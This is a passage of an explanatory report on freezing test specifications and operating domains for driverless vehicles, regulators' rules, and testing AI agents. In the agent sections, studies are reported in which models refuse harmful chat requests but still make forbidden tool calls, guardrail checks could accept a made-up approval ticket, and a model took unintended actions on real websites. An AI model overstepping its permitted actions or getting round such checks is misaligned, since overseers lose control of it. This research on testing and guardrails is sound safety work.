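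Even without changing any definitions, a company could choose which result to advertise. One study of Waymo's cars produced accurate figures ranging from 35% to 91%. The crash reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), which suggests that inconsistency in which crashes are police-reportable may explain some of the gap. The cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

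### What the RAVE checklist adds

Researchers from universities, insurers, IIHS and driverless-vehicle companies, including four people at Waymo, have tried to make these choices easier to check. Their *RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare driverless crash rates with a benchmark. It marks some items as required and others as recommended.

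| Choice | RAVE item | What IIHS did |
|---|---|---|
| Crash definition | Address differences in reporting (required) | Kept the crashes it judged police-reportable |
| Exposure | Match the units (required); address differences in driving conditions (recommended) | Used human miles from the same places and period |
| Location | State the road types and areas (required) | Gave separate results for three cities |
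| Supervision | State whether a human operator was present (required) | Separated 64 driverless crashes from 25 supervised ones |
| Exclusions | Explain which outcomes and analyses were left out (recommended) | Calculated no rates for Cruise, Zoox and others, because their mileage was unavailable |

Scanlon and colleagues also require researchers to favour conservative choices, so that any remaining error makes the driverless system look less safe. They recommend repeating the analysis with different assumptions. Doing so in an earlier Waymo study showed that about half of the reported crashes involved a speed change of less than 1 mph, so the result depended heavily on whether such light contacts counted. They warn against using a fall in minor crashes to claim a similar fall in deaths.

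None of the 15 recommendations requires researchers to fix their analysis before seeing the data. A team could try six definitions, choose the most flattering and explain it well. The conservative-choice rule would discourage this, but a reader who sees only the final definition cannot easily tell whether the team followed it.

The later paper by Waymo's researchers fills much of this gap. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues want companies and researchers to publish their benchmarks before a fleet has driven any miles, or at least before it has driven many. The plan would name the research questions, data sources, crash outcomes and adjustments, and estimate when there will be enough data for a clear result. Researchers would also choose the reporting period before the analysis. Otherwise, as the data grow, someone can wait until one of many measures looks good and publish only that one.

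Publishing the same measures regularly also helps, because readers notice if one disappears. Waymo publishes running figures for its driverless fleet, which had covered about 271 million miles by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark predicts, or roughly three instead of 58. But the underlying definitions can change without any decision by the company. Waymo's data release notes mention that the federal reporting order changed after 16 June 2025, partway through the series.

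Regulators did not design crash reports for comparing companies. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract" that specifies the outcome, exposure, domain and comparison group before anyone interprets such data. They also note that the company under evaluation usually holds the best data and has an interest in the result. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. It considers the present data inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

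### When an exclusion is fair

Developers can justify some exclusions, because a system should not be blamed for a use it was never meant for. If someone trucks the hospital shuttle to a motorway and it crashes there, we learn almost nothing about hospital deliveries. Scanlon and colleagues similarly accept that a study can leave out night-time crashes if the vehicles operate only by day.

The fairness of an exclusion depends on whether the developers wrote it down before the event and whether the deployed system enforces it. If the hospital shuttle slides into a bollard on snow, for example, outsiders can check whether the developers had already excluded snow in writing and whether the deployed shuttle enforces that limit.

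| | The shuttle refuses to drive on snow | The shuttle drives on snow anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The specification excluded snow before the trial | The exclusion is fair: someone must have overridden the shuttle to get it there | The failure counts, because the shuttle did not keep to its ODD |
| The developers excluded snow after the crash | The failure counts against the old version; the exclusion can apply to the next one | The failure counts, and the next version has the same problem |

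MCAS shows why writing down an exclusion is not enough. In 2014, Boeing told Southwest Airlines in a presentation that MCAS operated outside the normal operating envelope and was not active in normal operation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two years later, a Boeing engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if its sensor data were faulty, but it did not shut down in either crash. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS within the normal envelope, despite the exclusion Boeing had described. Uber's designers made a similar mistake when they left jaywalkers out of their software's predictions, although nothing kept jaywalkers off the test route.

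Enforcement can come from people instead of software. The hospital could have a porter lock the shuttle in its bay whenever snow is forecast. The developers would then have to include the porter in the test, as they do the supervisor.

No software can stop a speeding van from hitting the shuttle from behind, so it would be harsh to call that crash a breach of the specification. The crash still belongs in the record, because a needless stop by the shuttle may have caused it. Waymo includes crashes in its comparison regardless of who was at fault, so it doesn't have to settle each dispute first. The shuttle's developers could likewise publish the total number of collisions, the number they attribute to the shuttle, and the reason for each exclusion. If they excluded three of the 300 runs under a rule written before the trial, they would report 297 clean runs and three exclusions, and then drive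 three more.

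## When should the specification be frozen, and how may it change afterwards?

Developers who write an exclusion rule after the trial can write it to suit the results, but those who write it on the first day of the project may know too little about the shuttle to write a good one. They need a period when they can change anything in the specification, a date when they freeze it, and a procedure for changing it afterwards.

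### Explore, pilot, freeze, test, report

While exploring, the developers can change the software, the route and the limits as often as they like. They log every run because they use the failures in the hazard analysis, but none of these runs counts towards the pass criteria.

The testers then run a pilot, a rehearsal of the trial that uses a draft of the specification, mainly to test the rules. They might score 100 pilot runs and discover that the two rain instruments disagree, or that nobody can decide whether a lowered tail lift is part of a van. They correct the draft and discard the scores. They should also apply the draft criteria to old logs, because a criterion that produces an odd result on a familiar run may be badly worded.

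A reasonable time to freeze the specification is after 100 pilot runs in a row have required no change to the draft. This is only a rule of thumb, since anyone who pilots for long enough will eventually get such a streak. The developers then freeze the specification, the software version, the test plan and the program that scores the logs, and start the confirmatory test. They complete the planned number of runs unless they have to stop for safety.

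Afterwards the developers report every deviation, including what the text required, what happened instead, and whether anyone knew the results when they made the decision. If one rain instrument loses power on runs 88 to 91, the scoring rules given earlier allow those runs to count as failures but not as clean runs. If the developers think the hospital's weather station is good enough to fill the gap, they can also publish the total using its data, beside the verdict under the frozen text. They also describe the pilot, as Vaccaro's template requires for experiments on language models.

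A failed trial has to lead to a real change in the shuttle or in the claim. If the developers only reset the counter after each failure, a shuttle that fails in 0.5% of runs will eventually complete 598 clean runs in a row without becoming any safer. This takes about 3,800 runs on average, or just over a year at ten runs a day.

### Who keeps the frozen text

The developers can prove that the specification has not changed by using a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, moving one comma changes the hash. A hash does not show when it was computed, so the developers have to publish it or give it to somebody else before the first run.

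A hash also does not show how many specifications the developers froze. They could freeze ten, one excluding rain, another excluding night operation and so on, and later produce whichever fits the results. So they need a custodian outside the development team to number and list every version. The hospital's safety office could do this if nobody there is responsible for the delivery schedule.

The custodian can also receive the data directly from the independent instruments and withhold the running score from the developers until the trial ends, but the developers should hear about dangerous events at once.

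For borderline runs, the custodian can hide the outcome from the assessors by cutting the video a few seconds before the event. The assessors then judge whether the shuttle was inside its ODD when the video stops. The batch must also include some clean runs, because assessors who receive only failures will soon guess the outcome. If two assessors disagree, the cautious scoring rule applies.

### A criterion reported as failed

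Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, followed part of this procedure in a driving study. They built a safety layer in which a small language model estimates what a nearby vehicle intends to do, such as merge or pass. If the car's planned manoeuvre conflicts with that estimate, the layer blocks the manoeuvre and corrects the plan. They tested it on recorded footage of five failures, including one in which a car left a rural road just after an oncoming pickup had passed.

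The first version raised nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, all because the software scored "uncertain" as half a conflict. Xu and Sankar redesigned the scoring so that an uncertain estimate counted as no opinion. Before building the new version, they fixed their acceptance criteria and named one threshold as the only setting they would retune.

One criterion allowed at most 0.5 false alarms per minute, and the new version passed with 0.34. Another required a warning in all five cases before the car began to drift. The new version warned in time in three, and Xu and Sankar reported the criterion as "failed as written".

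On the rural road, the warning came 68 milliseconds after the drift began but 166 milliseconds before the car left its lane corridor. They say the criterion should have used the moment the car left the corridor, which would have made the score four out of five. They kept the original wording and published both figures. The first version had also missed the drift on that clip, by 72 milliseconds, so applying the draft criterion to the old logs might have exposed the problem before they froze the wording.

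In the other miss, the first version had warned 0.1 seconds before the drift, while the new version warned 1.1 seconds after it. The logs showed that the early warning came from the same scoring fault as the false alarms, so the first version had been right by accident. If Xu and Sankar had dropped the criterion, readers would have had less reason to ask why a better design warned later.

The study is a good example of honest reporting but a weak confirmatory test, because Xu and Sankar tried the redesign on the data that had revealed the fault. They had already replayed the old logs and found that changing one score removed all nine false alarms. They acknowledge that they reused the data by design. The new version passed with two false alarms in 5.9 minutes, but that count gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.1 per minute, more than double the permitted rate. On eight minutes of unfamiliar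 highway footage, where the lane detector could rarely find the yellow centre line it relied on, the new version raised 7.5 false alarms per minute. They reported that result separately, as outside the domain they had tuned the system for.

They also disclosed that a program meant to compare three scoring methods had run the same one three times. Correcting this error reversed one of their conclusions.

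### Does freezing lock in ignorance?

The drift criterion supports a common objection to freezing, that people must commit to rules when they know least. The harm here was small, because one line in a table reads "fail" and anyone who thinks the wording was wrong can use the other figure.

Freezing a badly worded criterion does more harm when something depends on the verdict. If the hospital's contract ends automatically after a failed trial, the criterion could end a good project. At ten runs a day, repeating a 598-run trial takes two months, so the developers will be under pressure to avoid repeating it. It would be better for the contract to require a review after a failure, and keep the failure on record, than to let anyone rewrite the criterion.

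Developers can also reduce the problem by freezing parts of the specification at different times. The hospital can forbid the shuttle from blocking the ambulance entrance before anyone builds it, because that rule comes from the hospital's needs. The rain limit depends on how well the sensors work, so it should stay open until the pilot. For the statistics, everything only needs to be fixed before the first run that counts.

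The objection is strongest for systems whose limits nobody can sensibly write down. Limits on rain, light and speed are manageable, but an aircraft's landing speed may depend on several kinds of weather at once, in ways that experts find hard to specify in advance.

### Drawing the boundary from data

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center argue that experts usually define the ODD early in development and leave it incomplete. They propose deriving it instead from recordings, which they say contain the real connections between conditions. They tried the method on artificial data and on an aviation case.

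Each recorded condition that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point. A new condition x gets a score from every anchor, close to 1 if it is very similar and close to 0 if it is very different. The method combines the scores like this:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. In an example with rain only, there are two anchors, at 1 and 2 mm/h, and the score from each falls off as a bell curve with a width of 0.5 mm/h. Rain of 1.5 mm/h scores 0.61 from each anchor, and these scores combine to 0.85. Rain of 3 mm/h has a combined score of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, rain of 1.5 mm/h is inside the ODD and rain of 3 mm/h is outside.

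Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using recordings held back from the anchor set. The developers choose what share of good conditions the boundary may wrongly exclude. If they allow 5% and have 200 held-back recordings, the threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest score among them.

The method can also use recordings of conditions that do not belong in the ODD. In the example, rain of 2.5 mm/h scores 0.61, so it would be inside the ODD. If the developers label it as outside, the program narrows the curves around the nearest anchors until the condition's score falls below a set maximum. This guarantees that every condition labelled as outside is excluded from the ODD.

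That guarantee is useful for drawing a boundary, but it would invalidate a test on the same data. A developer could easily label the conditions of each failure as outside the operating domain, though Christensen and colleagues do not suggest this. The program would then draw the boundary to exclude every failure, and the shuttle would have a perfect record inside it.

Suppose the developers make 1,000 runs and may exclude each failure together with the 19 runs most like it. They can exclude 20 failures this way and still have 600 clean runs, enough to claim a failure rate below the hospital's limit of 0.5%. A shuttle with a true failure rate of 1%, twice that limit, would have 20 or fewer failures, and so could pass, more than 99% of the time.

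The held-back recordings do not solve this, because they test whether the boundary fits the recorded conditions, not whether the shuttle drives safely inside it. The developers need one set of data to draw the boundary, another to set the threshold, and new runs to test the shuttle. If they keep to that order, the method fits well into the exploring phase, and they can freeze the resulting boundary like any other. The custodian would have to keep the anchor points and the program as well as the threshold, since porters and testers cannot read such an ODD from a table.

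### Which changes restart the count

People will want to make changes after the trial. Developers should start with the links between the specification and the hazard analysis to see what a proposed change affects. If it affects a hazard, a cause of a hazard or an assumption behind a limit, they have to repeat that part of the analysis. Boeing did not consistently do this when it extended MCAS. Otherwise, it may be enough to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still works.

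| Proposed change to the shuttle | Hazard analysis | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the specification | None | None, but the text gets a new version number |
| Replace a worn tyre with the same model | None | Regression tests of stopping distance |
| Compress stored video with a new program | None, once someone has shown that it can't slow the driving software | Regression tests, including response times |
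| Install new braking software | Everything that involves braking | Stopping tests, the dummy test at the van bay and a new count of runs |
| Drive at 15 km/h beside the van bay | The hazard of people stepping out | The dummy test, with the vans further away, and new runs |
| Give one supervisor two shuttles | Everything that relies on the supervisor, with a new human factors review | Drills in which both shuttles stop at once, and new runs |
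| Allow light snow | All of it | Sensor and braking tests on snow, and new runs on snow |

Some changes can have larger effects than they appear to. For example, changing the colour of the shuttle's status light does not affect the driving software, but pedestrians may have learned that the old colour means the shuttle is waiting for them.

Regression tests can also miss rare faults. If an update introduces a fault that appears in one run in 100, 200 ordinary runs have an 87% chance of revealing it. If the fault appears in one run in 1,000, the chance is 18%. The developers can improve these odds by choosing scenarios that stress the altered part, but they still need to justify relying on the rest of the old evidence. After twenty small updates, each plausibly justified, the shuttle may be rather different from the one originally tested, so it would be sensible to repeat the full trial after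 a fixed number of updates. The problem is harder for software agents, because a supplier may replace the underlying model and leave the evidence out of date.

### Changes agreed before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing each one, and the likely effect on benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. Congress added these plans to the law in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

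A hypothetical company sells software that flags possible strokes on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan could be to retrain the software for a third make, test it on 500 scans kept out of the training data, and release it only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes. If the software finds 93%, the company can't release the update under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to start flagging tumours, because that would be a different use.

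The shuttle's version 1.0 could contain a similar plan to raise the rain limit from 2.5 to 4 mm/h. The plan would list the hazards to reconsider, the stopping distances to measure and the 598 clean runs to complete in rain between those two rates. If the shuttle failed the test, the limit would stay at 2.5 mm/h. The developers would choose the new limit and its test before seeing the shuttle in heavier rain, so they could not fit either to the results. A plan that merely allowed "improvements in wet weather" would not restrict them.

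The same approach works for widening a domain in stages:

| Stage | Domain | Precaution | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry daylight | An attendant walks beside the shuttle with a stop button | 598 clean runs in dry daylight |
| 2 | Dry nights added | An attendant at night only | 598 clean runs on dry nights |
| 3 | Rain up to 2.5 mm/h added | An attendant in rain only | 598 clean runs in rain, after which the attendant leaves |

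A run counts as failed if the attendant has to press the button. At ten daylight runs a day, the first stage takes about two months. If rain falls on one day in ten, the third stage would take about 20 months at the same pace. The developers could finish it in under seven months by making 30 runs on each wet day, although runs on the same wet afternoon are not fully independent. Because the stages are slow, somebody will probably suggest skipping the last one.

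### What vehicle regulators require

The UN vehicle forum adopted its rules for driverless vehicles twice in June 2026, because not all countries belong to the same treaty. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* says its members accept one another's vehicles without further checks.

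Both require a declared ODD, a safety case and in-service monitoring. According to Sidley, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and authorities can demand audits or further tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

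| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Adopted in June; each country decides how to put it into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027; if adopted, it takes effect then |
| UN guidance on both | Submitted to the forum in November; a vote may follow in March 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022; amended in March 2026 |
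| US rule on driving performance | At the earliest stage, with no proposed text |

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposed passage on new areas of operation. Under the proposal, a manufacturer might not need to change the operational design domain (ODD) if the new area lies within it and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or people's behaviour in the new area differ from those the system has been shown to handle.

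Under this passage, the shuttle could perhaps move to a second campus with similar paths and weather without a new ODD. A campus in a country that drives on the other side of the road would need an amended safety case. The proposal is looser than HORIBA MIRA's advice to tie evidence to a named place, because a slightly different road marking might affect the shuttle without changing any traffic law. The proposal is also only guidance. A May draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), explains the rules without adding obligations, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption.

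Governments are already discussing how to revise the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has listed places where Regulation No. 185 sets a requirement but gives no method for assessing it. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators check how a company manages its AI, including its change control, so they would not have to reapprove each updated model. The FDA's approach is stricter because it reviews the specific changes and their tests before letting a company make them without further approval.

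The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than for a human-driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. A manufacturer that removes heavy rain from the ODD also removes it from this comparison. That is fair if the vehicle actually stays off the road in heavy rain, but it gives the manufacturer a strong interest in where the ODD's boundary is set.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), is stricter about cars that park themselves. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios within the ODD. The operating manual must contain a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. However, the manufacturer still describes the ODD and selects the relevant scenarios from a standard list.

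The United States has no federal performance standard for driverless cars, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, announced in March 2026 that it had started work on one. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), such a standard must be practicable and use objective terms and tests. The federal rulemaking agenda scheduled the first request for public comments for October 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published that request yet. The agency is separately collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

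None of these rules appears to stop a manufacturer from testing in private, narrowing the ODD to exclude the conditions where the system failed, and then applying for approval of the narrower ODD. Manufacturers must declare an ODD, but apparently they do not have to file it before testing or disclose the versions they abandoned. An authority could close much of this gap by using its existing powers to choose new tests after the manufacturer has submitted its ODD. Those tests would be confirmatory even if the manufacturer's own were not. They would be far too short to detect rare failures, so the authority would also need to ask for a dated list of every earlier ODD and trial.

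### An experiment on public roads

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticises the EU regulation on different grounds. Eriksson argues that nobody can fully inspect or verify a driverless car's behaviour in a laboratory, and that European regulators have therefore moved part of the test onto the road. The ODD limits where the car may drive, scenario tests check its overall behaviour, and monitoring continues after it goes on sale. Eriksson argues that approval never settles the remaining risks, and that the public is subject to an endless experiment in which regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

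The description seems right, but it is hard to see how approval could settle those risks. No test track can supply the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. A regulator that insisted on certainty beforehand would have to ban the cars, leaving people with the risks of human driving, which the early crash comparisons suggest may be higher.

Regulators can instead limit how many people face the risk while they learn. The EU has so far allowed fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission plans to lift that limit first for self-parking cars, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h. NHTSA has also begun to grant some exemptions from its vehicle standards in steps, so a company can start with a small, slow service and later ask for a wider authorisation. NHTSA says fixed terms for a vehicle's whole life are often impractical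 because the software and the ODD change.

Unlike the FDA's plans, NHTSA's steps cover only what the vehicle can do now. The agency deliberately leaves future changes for later, and its notice does not specify what evidence a company needs for the next step. This makes approval faster, but a company could decide which results to present after seeing them.

Monitoring finds problems that earlier checks missed. Between June and December 2025, companies reported to NHTSA 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Eriksson could reasonably answer that the public was exposed to those faults before monitoring found them.

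The criticism is therefore a good reason to demand more from each stage. The people nearby should be able to find out what the developers are testing and what result would end the trial. Somebody other than the developers should be able to reverse a stage. The hospital's patients did not volunteer to share a path with the shuttle. If the shuttle fails in the rain during stage 3, the hospital can return it to stage 2 the same day and have porters carry the supplies in wet weather.

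## Can the scope of a general-purpose AI agent be frozen?

The hospital can return the shuttle to stage 2 because the shuttle does one job, under conditions that fit in a short table. Suppose the hospital also installs a software agent to keep the wards stocked. A language model chooses each of the agent's steps and carries it out through tools, which are functions in other software that can, for example, search a database or send an email. If a nurse asks for more dressings, the agent might check the stock, find a cheaper supplier on the web, email that supplier and place an order. The developers never told it to look for a new supplier or tested it on that supplier's website.

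### What replaces weather and roads

The ordering agent, which is unaffected by rain, depends on the data it can read, the permissions on its account, the people who give it instructions and the software it connects to. Any of these can change while the agent stays the same, for example when the finance office raises the account's spending limit.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, extend the ODD to cover such conditions. They keep the physical surroundings, the sensors and the context, such as time of day, and add governance (who has authorised what) and social context (such as privacy), which road vehicles mostly do without. They also give the agent an "autonomy envelope", which sets its level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The envelope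 shrinks when conditions get worse. For example, the ordering agent might be allowed to spend up to £200 per order in office hours but only to draft orders at night, and it might have to stop for a check after 20 tool calls.

A limit on the number of steps is useful because errors build up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step job finishes without error 82% of the time and a 100-step job only 37%. These figures assume that the steps are independent. That is optimistic in one respect, because an agent that misreads the stock level at step 2 will base everything afterwards on the wrong number.

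### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The most thorough study of how this affects testing concerns military command and control, a much harder setting than hospital supplies. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced a network of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines what such testing could establish. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions they make about the system under test, all of which agents weaken.

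| What testers assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It puts together new sequences of actions as it runs |
| They can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | It can gain tools and further agents after the test |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
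| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour without an update |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other text that they write on the spot |
| A supervisor can understand it and step in | It can act too fast, or too opaquely, for that |

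One of their scenarios illustrates the trouble with sampling. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the main force's protecting unit an hour before the main force goes into action. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit", test one and assume the result applies to the other. The shuttle's testers make a similar assumption about wet runs, but with much better reason.

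Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The test results may be accurate and the claim clear, but the results no longer give good grounds for predicting what the agent will do in service. They reached this conclusion by comparing descriptions of test methods with descriptions of agents, and ran no trials to see how far the methods fail. They also note that classified programmes may have dealt with some of the problems.

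They find no support in the published record for a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think developers could still support narrower ones, if the methods mature:

- people may trust the agent for one role in a stated context, such as proposing plans for staff to approve (a "bounded mission envelope");
- testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable;
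- software checks the most consequential actions before the agent can carry them out;
- results vary between identical runs by no more than a measured amount.

The mission envelope is equivalent to an operational design domain (ODD), an idea Richard and colleagues take from driverless cars. They doubt that it transfers easily, because road types and speeds are fairly simple to write down in advance and a battlefield is not. Unlike bad weather, an enemy will also deliberately look for whatever the envelope leaves out.

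### Evidence that ages without an update

Change control, as described for the shuttle, starts when somebody proposes a change, but an agent with a memory can change without anyone proposing it. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps track of the ships around a naval task group and passes its picture from one watch to the next. That picture includes the agent's own inferences from earlier observations, which aren't marked as such, so the officer who takes over can't tell which contacts a sensor picked up and which the agent inferred. The software version is still the one that passed the test, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested state, but it would also remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

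One answer is to set a date or event at which the test evidence expires, and to name a person who must then decide what happens next. One way to detect such an event is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as it was when it passed, including its memory. The testers regularly give the twin a sample of live inputs and compare its actions with those of the agent in service.

For the ordering agent, the testers would first run identical copies on the same requests to see how often they differ by chance. Suppose they differ on 3 requests in 100. If the agent and its twin differ on 12 in 100 two months later, something other than chance is almost certainly responsible. Testers can easily skip the first measurement, but without it they could mistake chance variation for a real change. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents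 had reported effects smaller than the variation between identical runs.

The comparison does not show which copy is right. The agent in service may have learned that a ward has closed, in which case the twin is wrong. Richard and colleagues also leave open how large a difference should trigger a new test, so the hospital would have to choose a threshold before launch, partly by guessing.

### A test specification for a bank's agent

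Banks already use agents, and Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, have drafted a standard form for saying what one may do. A profile covers a single agent as a single institution has set it up, including its model, tools and account permissions. The scope has four axes, one of which is a pair of lists:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

- T is the autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent can only read or suggest) to T4 (it acts without approval inside fixed limits).
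- O is the ODD, which here means the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions. They come from a list of twelve classes, graded by how hard an action is to undo and how serious its consequences are, from reading a record to creating further agents.
- C is the control envelope, the set of restrictions around the agent, such as read-only accounts, spending caps and approval steps. Unlike the shuttle's safety envelope, it lists mechanisms as well as limits.

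Hsu and colleagues work through the case of an agent that handles alerts about possible money laundering. Each part of its scope leads to a test that the agent, or the bank, can fail:

| Axis | What the profile states | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: the agent works through the alert, and an analyst approves before anyone settles the case | The log shows analysts approving almost everything by reflex |
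| ODD | Alerts on retail accounts for two patterns: rapid movement of funds, and structuring (splitting up payments to avoid a reporting threshold) | The agent carries on with an alert about sanctions evasion |
| Actions | Permitted: read the case, query transactions, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome. Prohibited: close a case, file a report with the regulator, contact a customer, freeze an account | The agent's account has permission to close cases |
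| Control envelope | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence | The account turns out to have write access |

Suppose the agent is working on an alert within its domain, about a string of cash deposits each just below the reporting threshold. It then finds payments to a company owned by a second company, which is owned by a third one abroad. The profile excludes complex shell structures, so the agent has left its ODD halfway through a case. It should recognise this and halt, refuse or escalate, as the profile specifies. Escalating seems best here, because a specialist will want to see what the agent has already found.

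If the agent instead writes a recommendation, it has failed, even if the recommendation is correct. The shuttle also fails if it keeps driving through heavy rain, even if it makes its delivery safely. If an analyst tells the agent to file the report with the regulator, the agent must refuse for a different reason. Filing is a prohibited action, even in simple cases.

The bank can test this by mixing excluded cases into the agent's work. As with the shuttle's exits from its ODD, the agent would need to give 59 correct responses in a row, and the result would hold only for cases like those in the test. Deciding which cases count as excluded is harder. The shuttle's testers can measure rain with an instrument, but the bank has to rely on people's judgement of when a company structure becomes "complex". Two specialists should therefore label the cases before they see what the agent did.

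A profile also has floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average results are. This agent's floors include never trying to file a report and never inventing facts in a narrative. An attempt to file counts against the agent even if software blocks it, so the rule is stricter than the aviation standard, which treats a monitor's intervention as normal operation. The profile expires after one month, or sooner if the bank changes the model, the tools, the controls or the types of alert. A one-month limit would be unworkable for the shuttle, which needs two months to complete 598 runs. The agent could process 598 test alerts in a night, although people might need much longer to check the narratives.

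The form is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues report no results from using it. They plan to first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. If the two descriptions differ, the rest of the scheme will be of little use.

### Forbidden actions as checks on tool calls

An agent is easier to test than a shuttle in one respect. It acts by sending tool calls, each containing the name of a tool and the values to use, and the log keeps an exact copy of every call. A short program can then check whether a call breaks a rule.

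Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 20 such programs, one for each tool in a set covering finance, healthcare, education and law. One kind reports a violation if a call requests protected data. Another reports one if the approval ticket field is missing, empty or filled with something like "skip_approval". They then tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses to carry it out. They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, in matched sets of three that presented the same request as plain chat, with tools available, and with both tools and added pressure to comply.

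The five models tested refused some harmful requests in chat but made the forbidden call when they had tools, so a chat-only test would have missed those calls. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and an ordinary prompt, it made a forbidden call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. For the other four models the figure was between 10% and 29%. Reminding the models about safety helped, but Qwen3-14B still made forbidden calls on 39% of the requests it had refused, compared with 63% under a neutral instruction.

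Command R 7B has the lowest figure, but it avoided some violations by making few tool calls. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

All five are fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the percentages may not apply to the leading systems. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The checks reported violations in 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, and they would apparently accept a made-up ticket number that looked genuine. A stronger check would look up the number in the bank's records.

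Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without executing them, so the dangerous ones did no harm. Testing with live tools is riskier. Richard and colleagues note that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic's October 2026 report, described unintended actions that its model Claude had taken on real websites. Developers therefore need software that enforces the agent's limits during testing as well as in service.

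### Rules that code can and cannot enforce

The same kind of check can block a call before it takes effect, much as a runtime monitor brakes the shuttle. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails. They are ordinary code and always give the same result for the same call, unlike a second language model that judges the first.

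Hong and colleagues checked which rules code could enforce for three agents, which handled airline bookings, a car's controls and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed elaborate checks, and most needed a simple one, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. Language models wrote the rules for that agent because the original test had none, so its share may not match what a real hospital would find.

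The rules that code could not enforce were mainly of four kinds:

- how the agent should speak, for example in a neutral tone;
- not inventing information;
- following a procedure in the right order;
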